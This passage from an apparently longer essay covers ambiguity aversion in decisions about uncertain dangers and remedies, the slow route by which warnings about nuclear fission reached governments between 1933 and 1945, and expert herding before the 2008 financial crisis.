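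Looking only at the worst case is extreme, however. The rule also makes it hard to separate beliefs from caution, since a wide set C could mean that a person knows little or that the person is very careful. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, keep these apart with the formula

value of an option = E_μ[φ(E_π[u])]

Here π is one possible set of odds. The person calculates the option's average value under each π, adjusts each result with the function φ, and then averages the adjusted results using weights μ, which show how plausible each π seems. If φ is a straight line, the adjustment makes no difference and the person just averages. If φ curves so that bad results count for more, the person is ambiguity averse, and as the curve gets more extreme the model approaches the worst-case rule. Klibanoff and colleagues give the example of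 a manager whose experts disagree about a venture's chance of success. In this case, μ reflects the manager's trust in each expert and φ reflects the manager's caution.

### Unknown dangers and unknown remedies

Two examples show how the same caution can push in either direction.

In the first example, a loss of 100 has a probability of either 1% or 9%, and both seem equally plausible. Preventing it completely costs 6. The average expected loss is 5, so someone who averages the two probabilities won't pay. The worst expected loss is 9, so someone who follows the worst-case rule will.

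In the second, a loss of 100 has a known probability of 10%, so the expected loss is 10. A programme costing 5 removes either 20% or all of that expected loss. The total cost with the programme is 5 if it works fully and 13 if it works badly, since 8 of the expected loss remains. Someone who averages the two will pay for the programme because 9 is less than 10, but someone who follows the worst-case rule won't because 13 is more.

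| | Do nothing | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown danger, average case | 5 | 6 |
| Unknown danger, worst case | 9 | 6 |
| Unknown remedy, average case | 10 | 9 |
| Unknown remedy, worst case | 10 | 13 |

Few people are as cautious as the worst-case rule requires. Ellsberg suggested using a weighted average of the best estimate and the worst case, with more weight on the worst case when confidence in the estimate is low. In both examples, the decision changes once the worst case gets more than a quarter of the weight. An official who gives it half the weight will pay for the first programme and refuse the second.

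The general result is close to the cost rule, p × e × L > C. If p and e can each fall anywhere in a range, a person who follows the worst-case rule acts when

highest plausible p × lowest plausible e × L > C

Uncertainty about the danger therefore makes preparation more attractive to a cautious government, while uncertainty about the remedy makes it less attractive. If the danger is between 1% and 9% and the remedy removes between 20% and 100% of it, such a government would value preparation at only 0.09 × 0.2 × 100, or 1.8. A study proving that the probability is 9% would leave that figure unchanged, but a trial showing that the remedy always removes at least 70% of the danger would raise it to 6.3. So people who want a cautious government to act on a vague warning may do better to test a remedy than to improve the forecast.

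By this standard, uncertainty about tsunami probabilities was a weak reason for TEPCO to postpone protection at Fukushima. Such ambiguity about the danger is a reason to go ahead with a cheap measure that has a fairly predictable effect, such as making a room watertight.

Peixin Liu, Hao Wang and Lihong Zhang use the smooth model to separate the two kinds of ambiguity in a climate model. According to KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025), a summary from the journal's publisher, the best policy without ambiguity cuts emissions by 51.49%. The cut rises to 56.93% with aversion to ambiguity about how strongly the climate responds to emissions, and to 54.11% with aversion to ambiguity about economic damage. It falls to 48.79% with aversion to ambiguity about the cost of reducing emissions.

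The effects run in the same directions as in the worked examples, but they are modest. Beliefs can matter much more in the model, because a decision-maker who thinks that scientists have overstated warming or its damage may choose far smaller cuts, or none. The model also calculates what a government should do given certain preferences, and governments may behave differently. *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy* (Barnett, Brock and colleagues, 2026) adds the value of research and development to this kind of calculation. That seems right, since research can turn an unknown remedy into a known one.

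Some evidence suggests that the public's preferences don't follow the theory. Aydogan, Eddai and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Attitudes and Willingness to Pay for Climate Mitigation*, measured people's attitudes to ambiguity about the climate and found that ambiguity may reduce how much mitigation they want. One possible explanation is that people see warming as a fact and the policy as a gamble.

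Ellsberg had similarly noticed that a familiar activity may be very risky, but its risks feel known, while the ambiguities of a new plan are easy to see. A cautious rule will therefore often favour current practice. He added that confidence in the familiar option may be "self-deceptive", because it can rest on ignoring dangerous possibilities. A warning of a sharp break implies that the familiar option has become ambiguous too. People who miss this implication will compare an apparently safe present with an uncertain plan, and their ambiguity aversion will favour doing nothing.

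*Ambiguity vs. Risk in Investment Decisions* (Flammer, Giroux and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that, under quite general conditions, ambiguity deters investment more than an equivalent risk does. But an investor can usually leave the money somewhere safe, whereas a government that decides against a flood wall is still exposed to flooding.

### Policymakers and urns in Paris

Experimenters have found ambiguity aversion among students, business owners, farmers and children. Berger and Bosetti (2020), in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, tested for it at the 2015 Paris climate conference. They interviewed 80 people from 49 countries, including 43 negotiators. Most of the others came from campaign groups and universities.

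Each person compared an urn of 50 red and 50 black balls with each of three alternatives, and could choose either urn or say they had no preference. They always picked the colour to bet on, so they had no reason to fear that someone had rigged the urn against them. A correct bet was worth €50, though only one respondent in 50 played for real money.

In one study, participants chose between an urn with a known mix of balls and Ellsberg's urn of 100 balls in unknown proportion. The known urn was chosen by 57.5% of them, while 15% preferred the unknown urn and 27.5% were indifferent. In a separate laboratory experiment with 189 students, 70.4% preferred the known urn.

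The interviewer also described an urn about which two experienced experts with excellent records disagreed. One said that all the balls were red, and the other said that they were all black. About 51% of the policymakers preferred the known urn, and 20% preferred this one. A minister whose advisers contradict each other is in a similar position, although real experts are seldom so certain.

A fair coin toss determined whether the remaining urn was all red or all black. The chance of winning was 50%, so anyone who avoided this urn may have had trouble combining probabilities. Berger and Bosetti included it to test whether such trouble explains ambiguity aversion. It seems to be only part of the explanation, because 22 of the 41 policymakers who correctly treated the coin urn as equal to the known one still avoided Ellsberg's urn. Better training in probability would probably not remove the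 aversion.

The result doesn't show how these people would respond to a warning. They were betting on a gain at roughly even odds, while a warning usually concerns a loss, often an unlikely one. They could also avoid the ambiguity without giving anything up by choosing the other urn, but a government rarely has an equally good alternative with known odds.

### A shared defence in Spain

Cabrales, Brañas and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Ambiguity in Strategic Environments*, used a game that is closer to preparing for a disaster. They recruited a representative sample of 1,500 people in Spain and told them they were in groups of five. Each member had €5 in a safe, and a thief might take everything. Members could put money into a common fund to make the safe more secure, without knowing what the others were giving.

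The fund needed either €5 or €10. In the version with known odds, each amount was equally likely. If the fund was large enough, there was a 90% chance of stopping the thief. If it was too small, there was a 90% chance of losing everything. The paper's introduction gives somewhat different odds from its description of the design. In other versions, the researchers didn't state how likely each amount was, gave only limits such as "at least" 80%, or did both.

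Under the worst-case rule, people should give more when the odds are vague, because they should plan for the €10 target and assume that any smaller fund will fail. But the average contribution was about €2.70 in every version, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Cabrales and colleagues conclude that policymakers dealing with problems like climate change need not worry too much about ambiguity.

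That conclusion may be too strong. The instructions never drew attention to the missing odds, whereas opponents of a real programme are likely to mention them often. The average group also raised more than €13, well over the highest target, so people had little reason to give more. This sample was hardly ambiguity averse either. When participants priced two bets that could each pay €2, one with known odds and one with unknown odds, the average difference was about two cents.

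The participants who did dislike ambiguity gave slightly less than the others, the opposite of what the worst-case rule predicts. Cabrales and colleagues suggest that pessimism can work against acting because the worst outcome is to pay a lot for protection and suffer the loss anyway. As in the second worked example, it was unknown whether the remedy would work, here partly because it depended on whether four strangers would contribute.

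### Insurers

Insurers regularly price risks whose odds are vague. In 1989 Robin Hogarth and Howard Kunreuther reported that professional actuaries asked for higher premiums when the probability of a loss was vague than when it was precise, even when the best estimate was the same. Kunreuther and other colleagues later found the same pattern among underwriters, who decide whether a company should offer cover and at what price.

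Birghila, Boonen and Ghossoub (2020), in *Optimal Insurance under Maxmin Expected Utility*, calculate that a buyer who follows the worst-case rule will also pay more for insurance as the range of plausible probabilities widens. Whether the insurer and the customer can still agree depends on who is more worried. If a loss of 100 has a probability of 1% to 9%, a very cautious insurer will want at least 9 plus its expenses. A customer who uses the midpoint, and so expects an average loss of 5, will refuse, and the danger will stay uninsured.

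Something like this happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, largely stopped covering terrorism, and American insurers began to exclude it from commercial policies. In 2002 Congress passed a law requiring the federal government to share insurers' losses from future attacks. Ambiguity was probably not the only cause. Insurers had just paid enormous claims, and one attack can damage many insured buildings at once, which would worry an insurer even if it knew the odds.

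An insurer can avoid a danger by refusing to cover it, but a country that refuses to prepare for a danger still faces it. A government official who refuses to prepare can sometimes escape blame, however, if the disaster would be seen as someone else's fault.

### Being watched and judged

Shawn Curley, Frank Yates and Richard Abrams tested several possible causes of ambiguity aversion in 1986 and found that people avoided the ambiguous option more often when others were watching and could judge them.

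In 2008 Stefan Trautmann, Ferdinand Vieider and Peter Wakker ran an experiment in which the prize was one of two films on DVD. When only the participant knew which film he or she wanted, nobody else could tell whether the participant had won, and ambiguity aversion disappeared. When the experimenters also knew the participant's preference, ambiguity aversion was as common as usual.

An observer can say that someone who lost a bet with unknown odds should have known better, whereas losing a bet on a fair coin is just bad luck. Auditors, journalists and political opponents can criticise an official in the same way, and more easily when the official acted on a vague warning. In the first worked example, an official who pays for the programme will usually have to defend spending 6 to protect against something that didn't happen, without an agreed probability to justify it. The programme is therefore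 the ambiguous bet for the official, even though it leaves the public better protected.

Asking for another study is a natural response to unknown odds, because an official can defend a committee's answer more easily than a personal guess. This may be partly why TEPCO referred its wave estimate to a society of engineers.

Fear of blame sometimes favours action. The aviation authorities who closed European airspace in 2010 would have faced far more blame for a crash than for stranded passengers. Officials are likely to choose whatever they could best defend at an inquiry, and after a recent disaster that may be an expensive precaution. It is also uncertain how far the laboratory results apply to officials. The Paris policymakers, who answered an interviewer's questions in person, were less ambiguity averse than students working at computers, but the two groups differed in so many other ways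 that the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of being watched.

### When people prefer not to know the odds

Some researchers doubt that ambiguity aversion is very strong. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve changed the odds of the known bet until people were indifferent between it and the ambiguous one. Most behaviour fitted the rule of treating unknown possibilities as equally likely, and ambiguity aversion was only a secondary effect. Cabrales and colleagues cite a study of games in which 32% of players sought ambiguity, 46% were neutral and 22% were averse.

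The pattern can also reverse for losses. Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen surveyed the experiments and found that people tend to avoid ambiguity when a gain is fairly likely or a loss is unlikely, but often prefer it when a loss is fairly likely. For example, many people would rather face an unknown chance of losing $100 than a 50% chance, perhaps because they can hope the unknown chance is lower. Far fewer experiments have tested losses than gains, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

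If this pattern holds for institutions, the effect of vague odds would depend on how likely the threat is. When a catastrophe is unlikely, ambiguity about the danger should make cautious people more willing to prepare, as long as they trust the remedy. When a threat is more likely than not, such as a new technology that is already taking a company's customers, vague odds may reassure managers. They could commission a study that would replace a range of 30% to 90% with a single estimate of 60%, but they may prefer to keep the range because its lower end gives them a reason to carry on as they are.

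## How a warning reaches someone who can act: nuclear fission, 1933 to 1945

The person who first sees a danger can seldom do much about it alone. The warning has to reach people with money and authority, often through several go-betweens, any of whom can delay or weaken it. In the case of the atomic bomb, letters, minutes and memoirs allow historians to date most of the steps in this process, from the first idea in 1933 to the American decision in late 1941 to pursue a bomb in earnest.

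### Szilard's patent

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a scientific meeting in England that hopes of getting energy by splitting atoms were "moonshine". The Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reported his remark in New Zealand. Rutherford was right about the methods of 1933, because physicists split atoms by firing protons at them, which used far more energy than it released.

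Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Germany to London, was annoyed when he read about the speech. Soon afterwards he thought of using neutrons, particles without electric charge that James Chadwick had discovered the year before. If an atom absorbed one neutron and released two, those two could trigger the same reaction in two more atoms, then four, then eight. After 80 doublings, this chain reaction would involve about as many atoms as half a kilogram of uranium contains.

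Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and asked the British War Office to keep it secret, but the War Office refused. According to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*, the Admiralty accepted the patent in February 1936, after an Oxford physicist wrote in support and Szilard described bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs", but it funded no research.

In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian of nuclear secrecy argues that the officials had good reason to ignore Szilard's idea. Szilard knew of no element that behaved as he needed, and no experiment supported his guesses. The patent was probably not yet a credible warning, since a well-informed person in 1934 had little reason to expect anyone to find such an element. Szilard also lost faith in the patent, and wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw it.

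That same month in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium atoms hit by neutrons break into large pieces, a process that physicists named fission. Szilard, by then in America, heard the news in January 1939. On the 26th he sent the Admiralty a telegram cancelling his letter.

### Fermi's ten per cent

Szilard expected the fragments to give off neutrons, which would make a chain reaction possible. He wanted physicists outside Germany to keep quiet about it, and he asked Isidor Rabi of Columbia University to pass this on to Enrico Fermi, an Italian Nobel Prize winner who had just moved there. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!", according to Szilard's memoir, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*.

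The two men went to ask Fermi why. He said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and when Rabi pressed him for a number, he said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

Szilard wrote that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. To Fermi this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, and to Szilard it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that both are normal uses of the word. Scientists are conservative when they assume that new results won't overturn what everyone believes, while safety engineers are conservative when they assume that things are more dangerous than they look. Two people can therefore agree that the probability is 10% and still disagree about what to do.

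Under the cost rule, the answer depends on how much the precaution costs. Szilard wanted, among other things, a cheap experiment to look for the neutrons, for which he needed a gram of radium. His wealthy friends asked how sure he was that it would work, so he borrowed $2,000 from a less wealthy inventor instead. On 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in a single afternoon.

Keeping quiet was harder, because scientists get credit for what they publish. Fermi disagreed with secrecy but agreed to go along with the majority. Then Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its own evidence that fission releases neutrons, and in April it published an estimate of how many each fission released. The Columbia group published as well. On 29 April *The New York Times* ran an article on the possibility of huge fission explosions, and on the same day German officials held a secret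 meeting on the subject. The German War Office set up a project immediately afterwards.

### Einstein's letter and the first $6,000

The US government had already heard from the physicists. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* records that George Pegram, the head of physics at Columbia, arranged for Fermi to brief the Navy in March 1939. The Navy expressed interest and asked the scientists to keep it informed. Szilard heard that Ross Gunn, a Navy adviser, had telephoned a colleague afterwards to ask whether Fermi was a Fascist. In July Gunn told Szilard that the Navy had almost no way to pay for such research.

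That month Szilard calculated that a chain reaction might work in a mixture of uranium and graphite, which slows neutrons and so makes them more likely to split uranium. He and Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, drove to Long Island to see Albert Einstein. They wanted him to warn Belgium, whose colony in the Congo had large amounts of uranium, against selling it to Germany. A refugee economist then introduced Szilard to Alexander Sachs, a banker's adviser who knew President Roosevelt. Sachs told him not to bother with government departments and offered to take a letter to the president in person.

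Einstein signed the letter on 2 August, and Sachs delivered it on 11 October. Accounts differ about who caused the 70-day delay. OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, a US Energy Department history, attributes it to Roosevelt, who was busy with the outbreak of war in Europe. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The S-1 Committee* (2017) attributes it to Sachs, who wanted to present the letter in person so that it would reach the president "by way of the ear". Szilard had come close to looking for another messenger.

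Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about the money, but at breakfast the next day he agreed to act. In *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein* (Roosevelt, 1939), he announced a board to investigate uranium. Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, chaired it, and the Army and Navy each sent an officer.

The board met on 21 October. Szilard recalls that the Army's representative, Colonel Adamson, said it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale won wars. Wigner answered politely that if morale won wars, perhaps the Army's budget could be cut. Adamson told them they could have their money, which was $2,000 for graphite, or about $6,000 including the experiments to follow.

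The money did not arrive until the spring of 1940. According to Szilard, nobody in the United States had run an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium since June 1939. The American Institute of Physics guide *nuclear fission* adds that other work continued, including research at Columbia on separating uranium isotopes. Private industry was no quicker than the government. Days before the meeting, Szilard had asked the Union Carbon and Carbide Company to lend him some graphite, and its research director replied that he couldn't gamble with the stockholders' money.

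Briggs also kept pushing away the people who knew most. In the spring of 1940 he didn't want Szilard and Fermi at a meeting about their own work, because the subject was secret. In June he called together a group of active researchers and began by telling them that he would dissolve the group at the end of the meeting. About half a million dollars was under discussion, and he explained that if the project failed, Congress might investigate, and it would look bad that some of the advisers were not long-standing American citizens.

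### What Frisch and Peierls changed

Until 1940, most physicists who thought about an atomic bomb expected it to be enormous. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, in Paris, estimated a critical mass of 44 tons, or 13 tons with a shell to reflect neutrons back. Einstein wrote in his letter that a ship might carry such a bomb into a port, but that it could be too heavy for an aircraft.

Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, the lighter isotope, which splits easily. In the autumn of 1939 Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee at the University of Birmingham, published a formula for the critical mass. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* notes that he put no numbers into it, because physicists knew the necessary quantities only roughly. Around February 1940 Otto Frisch, an Austrian refugee, asked Peierls what would happen with a lump of pure uranium-235.

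The answer was that about a pound of pure uranium-235 would explode. Pure uranium-235 doesn't need graphite to slow the neutrons, because fast neutrons can split it. A bomb needs fast neutrons, because with slow ones the uranium would heat up and fly apart before much of it had split.

The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* described a uranium bomb to the British government in a few pages. Frisch and Peierls wrote that it would release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite and would probably destroy the centre of a big city. They could not estimate the cost reliably but called it "certainly not prohibitive". They warned that Germany might already be working on the same idea and argued that, because no shelter would help, the best defence was to have a similar bomb. They named the critical size as the only uncertainty and said scientists could settle it as soon as they had separated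 a small amount of uranium-235.

*Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) finds that Frisch and Peierls's estimate of the critical size was far too low but judges their analysis "fundamentally sound". The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, though Ord notes that less than half of this would have been enough. Their argument didn't depend on an exact figure, because an aircraft could carry sixty times the mass they gave.

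Szilard and Einstein had told Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs were conceivable. Frisch and Peierls estimated how much material a bomb would need, and proposed a way to obtain it and a test of the weakest step. This gave officials who disliked unknown odds something specific to fund.

Their head of department, the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant, passed the memorandum to Henry Tizard, a senior government science adviser. Within weeks a committee code-named MAUD was at work. In July 1941 it reported a critical mass of 10 kilograms and said that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, which might be ready in about two years. The committee greatly underestimated the cost, pricing a plant that could make ten bombs a year at $20 million. The American plants for this type of bomb cost more than 40 times as much. A more accurate figure would have made the project harder to recommend.

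### The report in the safe

American researchers were still thinking about slow neutrons in 1941. In May a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, led by the physicist Arthur Compton, recommended six months of intensified work but thought that bombs could "hardly be anticipated before 1945". The date was right, but the committee had in mind a bomb that relied on slow neutrons, which would not have worked.

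The British sent their findings to Washington and heard nothing back. Oliphant flew over in the late summer of 1941 to find out why. He discovered that Briggs, whom he called "inarticulate and unimpressive", had put the reports in his safe without showing them to his committee. Oliphant instead persuaded Ernest Lawrence, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist at Berkeley, who took the case to Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of the government's wartime research.

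This story overstates Briggs's importance. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, taken from the official history, shows that Bush and his deputy James Conant had received a draft of the report in July from their office in London. Briggs was keeping the report from the scientists on his committee, who could have checked it, but his superiors already had the draft. Ord puts the delay at five months, which is too long if the report dates from July, as Ord also says.

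Conant had wanted to shelve uranium research until after the war. By September he said that if such a weapon was possible, "we must do it first". Compton's committee confirmed the British conclusions, and Bush sent its report to Roosevelt on 27 November, ten days before the attack on Pearl Harbor. In September 1942 General Leslie Groves took charge of the bomb programme, which became known as the Manhattan Project. Over the next three years the government spent more than 100 times as much on the bomb as it had in the previous three.

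Wellerstein considers the British report the turning point and doubts that Einstein's letter made much difference to when the United States got the bomb. The letter reached the president but led only to a small committee with a limited task.

### Why Britain moved first

The British, American and German governments all had access to much the same physics in the spring of 1939.

| | Germany | United States | Britain |
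|---|---|---|---|
| First official project or committee | April 1939 | October 1939 | Spring 1940 |
| Type of bomb considered | Probably never a fast-neutron bomb | Slow-neutron bomb until 1941 | Fast-neutron bomb from 1940 |
| Outcome | Low priority from 1942 | Full programme from 1942 | Judged feasible in 1941, but too big for Britain alone |

Germany achieved the least despite starting first, so getting the warning to the government quickly was not enough. According to Ord, about half of the German nuclear physicists cited by other scientists before 1933 had emigrated. Those who remained wrongly ruled out graphite after a faulty measurement. In April 1942 they showed that neutrons could multiply in a reactor, three months before the Americans did, but they never made a strong case for a much larger programme. Germany could probably have afforded one, since it spent more on the V-2 rocket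 than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project.

Secrecy did some harm in America. In May 1941 Compton's committee thought it vital that scientists on the project hear about one another's results, which suggests that they often didn't. But secrecy can't explain the slow start, because nearly all the physics was public in 1939. The British committee also worked in secret, and it finished its report in little more than a year.

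American officials plainly distrusted foreigners, but the standing of the person who delivered a warning seems to have mattered more than the nationality of the person who thought of it. Frisch and Peierls were refugees from enemy territory, and the British government still took up their idea within weeks. They had a respected colleague down the corridor who knew the right official, while Szilard needed an economist, a more famous physicist and a banker's adviser to reach the right official in America. The MAUD report also came from a committee of eminent scientists whom Bush and Conant already trusted.

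Briggs was slow, and a bolder chairman might have saved several months, but he was only part of the problem. Compton's committee noted in 1941 that Briggs was himself urging a more intensive effort, and Bush, his superior from June 1940, could have overruled him. Bush held back because he feared the research would produce only power and no weapon.

Honest doubt of this kind best explains the American delay. Bush and Conant changed course within a few months of seeing the fast-neutron argument, while Briggs was still in his post and the country was still at peace. But the British report brought both a new argument and more trusted messengers, so it is impossible to separate their effects completely.

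War also helps to explain the difference, since Britain was already fighting when Frisch and Peierls wrote. In America, Bush was pushing for a larger programme before Pearl Harbor, but the attack made it much easier to get money. War can also slow a nuclear programme. The Soviet Union had one from 1939 but gave it a much lower priority in 1941, because Germany had invaded and the country needed its scientists for more urgent work.

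These comparisons can't prove much, because the countries differed in many ways at once. Ord also warns against fitting general lessons too closely to one case, partly because the same start could have led to a different result. The popular version of the case is unreliable too, and anyone who relied on it might conclude that the way to get action is to have a famous scientist write to the president. Katja Grace studied the case for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to find out whether Szilard had predicted a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. MIRI's *New report* summarises the findings, which it says nobody had separately vetted. Szilard's patent neither kept the technology secret nor alerted the military, and Briggs's committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration.

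### Was the early delay an underreaction?

In 1939 there were good reasons to doubt that anyone could build a bomb during the war. Published estimates of the uranium needed ran to many tons. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had worked out that uranium-235 was the isotope that split easily, said that separating enough of it would mean turning the United States into "one huge factory". The American bomb programme ultimately cost about 0.4% of national income at its peak in 1944, but a government that had committed $2 billion on the evidence available in 1939 would have been reckless.

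Szilard was asking for money for early experiments, not the $2 billion for the full programme. Suppose officials had thought there was a 1% chance that a bomb was feasible in time, and had valued it at $10 billion. The expected benefit would be $100 million, far less than the cost of the full programme. Suppose also that the early experiments had a 2% chance of raising the probability to 50%, and would otherwise show that the idea was hopeless. If they succeeded, the programme's expected net value would be 0.5 × $10 billion − $2 billion, or $3 billion. A 2% chance of that is worth $60 million, 10,000 times what Szilard asked for.

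The numbers are invented, and spending $6,000 would not have given such a decisive answer. But the margin is so wide that the conclusion holds under much less favourable assumptions. Taking half a year to buy some graphite was an underreaction, even though it was reasonable not to build a bomb in 1939.

The delay did not let Germany win, because its programme never came close to a bomb. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known this. The warning about a German bomb was still credible, because fission had been discovered in Germany and the Allies had almost no information about the German programme.

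### Warnings about an arms race

By 1944 some of the scientists had begun to warn about what would happen after the bomb existed. Bohr thought that the United States and Britain should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, in the hope of agreeing on joint control and avoiding an arms race. He managed to see both Churchill and Roosevelt. Churchill rejected the idea outright. Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, but Roosevelt was probably just being agreeable when they met, because in September 1944 he and Churchill agreed to keep the project secret and to investigate Bohr.

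In June 1945 a group of scientists in Chicago led by James Franck made a similar argument in the Franck Report. They predicted that the Soviet Union could build its own bomb within a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would make later agreement on arms control much harder. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place first. A panel that included Fermi and Lawrence considered possible demonstrations and reluctantly concluded that none would end the war. In July Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first had a chance to surrender on terms it knew in full, but the petition never reached him.

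Poor access can't be the whole explanation, because Bush gave the same warning. He had more influence over nuclear policy than any other scientist, and in 1941 he had got President Roosevelt to back the bomb. In September 1945 he wrote to Truman that "a secret race on atomic bombs can lead to a very unhappy world".

The American government made one serious attempt at international control of nuclear technology. In March 1946 a group under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and its most dangerous nuclear plants. The American delegate to the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, added penalties that no country could veto, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Stalin had already expanded the Soviet nuclear programme after Hiroshima, and the country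 tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The government took about two years to act on the warning that a bomb was possible, and the warning about an arms race never led to an effective response. To build a bomb, the government could spend its own money in stages, using experiments to check its progress, and it would gain a powerful weapon if the scientists were right. Preventing an arms race meant giving up an advantage and relying on Stalin to cooperate, and no experiment could show in advance whether he would.

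Under the cost rule, an arms race was likely, but the apparent cost of acting was also high and nobody knew how much good it would do, so it is hard to say that Truman or Churchill underreacted by refusing to share the secret. Ord argues that they had little to lose by sharing it, since Soviet spies already had much of it, but accepts that the plan may not have been a good idea given what was known at the time.

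When Bush told Roosevelt about the British findings in 1941, the president restricted discussion of nuclear policy to a small group of senior officials. Bush then told the scientists to build the bomb and leave policy alone. Ord calls excluding the scientists a large mistake, because they had thought about the subject a great deal and the politicians gave it very little time. Asking the scientists for written advice would have taken much less effort, and the government could have ignored the advice if it was bad.

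## Herding among experts and the financial crisis of 2008

A warning that reaches the right office can still fail if other experts don't support it. Officials rarely have time to check a technical forecast, so they look at how many qualified people agree with it. This works well when the experts have formed their opinions independently, but if they have taken them from one another, a hundred experts may offer little more evidence than two.

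Herding means following what others say or do instead of one's own information. Intelligent and honest people do it, sometimes for good reasons. Before 2008, most economists, bankers and regulators missed or played down the dangers that led to the worst financial crisis since the 1930s, and many writers have blamed herding.

### Information cascades

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how people can rationally ignore their own evidence. Suppose bank managers decide one after another whether to treat a new type of bond as safe. At the start, the bond is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each manager has private evidence that is right 70% of the time, and can see what earlier managers did but not why. If a manager weighs both and still finds safety and danger equally likely, he or she follows the private evidence.

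The first manager's evidence points to safety, so he buys. The second also buys, so her evidence must point to safety too. If it had pointed to danger, she would have been at even odds and would have followed her own evidence and not bought. The third manager's evidence points to danger, but it cancels out just one of the two earlier signs of safety. He should therefore put the probability of danger at only 30%, so he buys as well.

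The third manager would have bought regardless of his own evidence, so the fourth learns nothing from his choice. She and everyone after her are in the same position as he was, a pattern called an information cascade. After a hundred purchases, the managers seem to agree overwhelmingly, but their choices reflect the evidence of only two people.

The first two managers both have correct evidence 49% of the time and are both misled 9% of the time. In the other 42% of cases their evidence conflicts, so the next manager faces even odds and the process starts again. About 16% of cascades therefore settle on the wrong answer (9 ÷ (49 + 9)). If 101 managers had instead pooled their evidence and followed the majority, they would have been wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

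A cascade is also fragile, so confidence that has lasted for years can disappear after a modest piece of news. If a regulator published one more sign of danger, as reliable as each manager's own, the next manager with worrying evidence would again consider danger and safety equally likely, and would act on that evidence.

The theory depends on people seeing what others do but not why, and on their choices being crude, such as whether to buy. If each manager announced a percentage, the others could work out the evidence behind it. Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky showed in 1998 that simple cascades can't form in a market where the price adjusts to reflect each trade. Growth forecasts are numbers and most securities have prices, so the simplest version of the theory fits finance rather poorly. It fits better where prices carry little information, as with complicated mortgage securities that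 investors seldom traded.

Laboratory evidence is mixed. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt (1997) produced cascades with students who guessed which urn a ball had come from. But Georg Weizsäcker (2010) combined data from 13 such experiments and found that people gave their own information much more weight than the information in other people's choices. They often failed to follow others when they would have earned more by doing so.

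### Being wrong alone

Experts may also believe a warning but keep quiet to protect their careers. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who care about their reputations may copy other managers and ignore substantial information of their own. This can be rational for the manager but bad for everyone else.

In the model, some managers have good judgement and others don't, and nobody knows which are which. Good managers' evidence reflects the same truth, while poor managers' evidence is noise. Good managers therefore tend to agree, even when an event that nobody could have foreseen proves them all wrong. When two managers disagree, observers suspect that at least one of them has poor judgement, but a mistake they both make looks more like bad luck. Moreno de Barreda summarises this as "share the blame" in the lecture slides *Reputational Herding*.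 Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) corrected one part of the argument in a comment on the paper, showing that managers will usually herd in this model even if good managers' evidence is no more alike than that of poor ones.

Suppose an economist gains 10 points of reputation for a lone warning that comes true and loses 10 for one that doesn't. Staying with the crowd loses the economist 2 points if there is a crash and nothing if there isn't. If p is the probability of a crash, the average change in reputation is 20p − 10 points for a warning and −2p for silence. Warning is better for the economist's reputation only if p is above about 45%. An economist who put the chance at 30% would therefore say nothing, although a government would want to prepare for a financial crisis at a much lower probability.

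Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced analysts of company earnings were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after making bold forecasts, even after allowing for accuracy. The inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus. *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn* (Loungani and Trehan, 2002) cites a study of economic forecasters in three countries, in which the previous month's average forecast strongly influenced each forecaster's next one. Such imitation can pull the whole group towards a number far from the truth.

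Other analysts exaggerate their differences. Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati (2006) compared analysts' forecasts with the earnings that companies later reported. They found that the forecasts lay too far from the consensus, whereas herding would have kept them too close to it. An analyst with slightly better news than the others tended to publish a number that was much too high. A forecaster who is right alone gets all the attention, and clients soon forget most of the misses. David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum (1999) found that the economic forecasters who had most to gain from publicity strayed furthest from the consensus.

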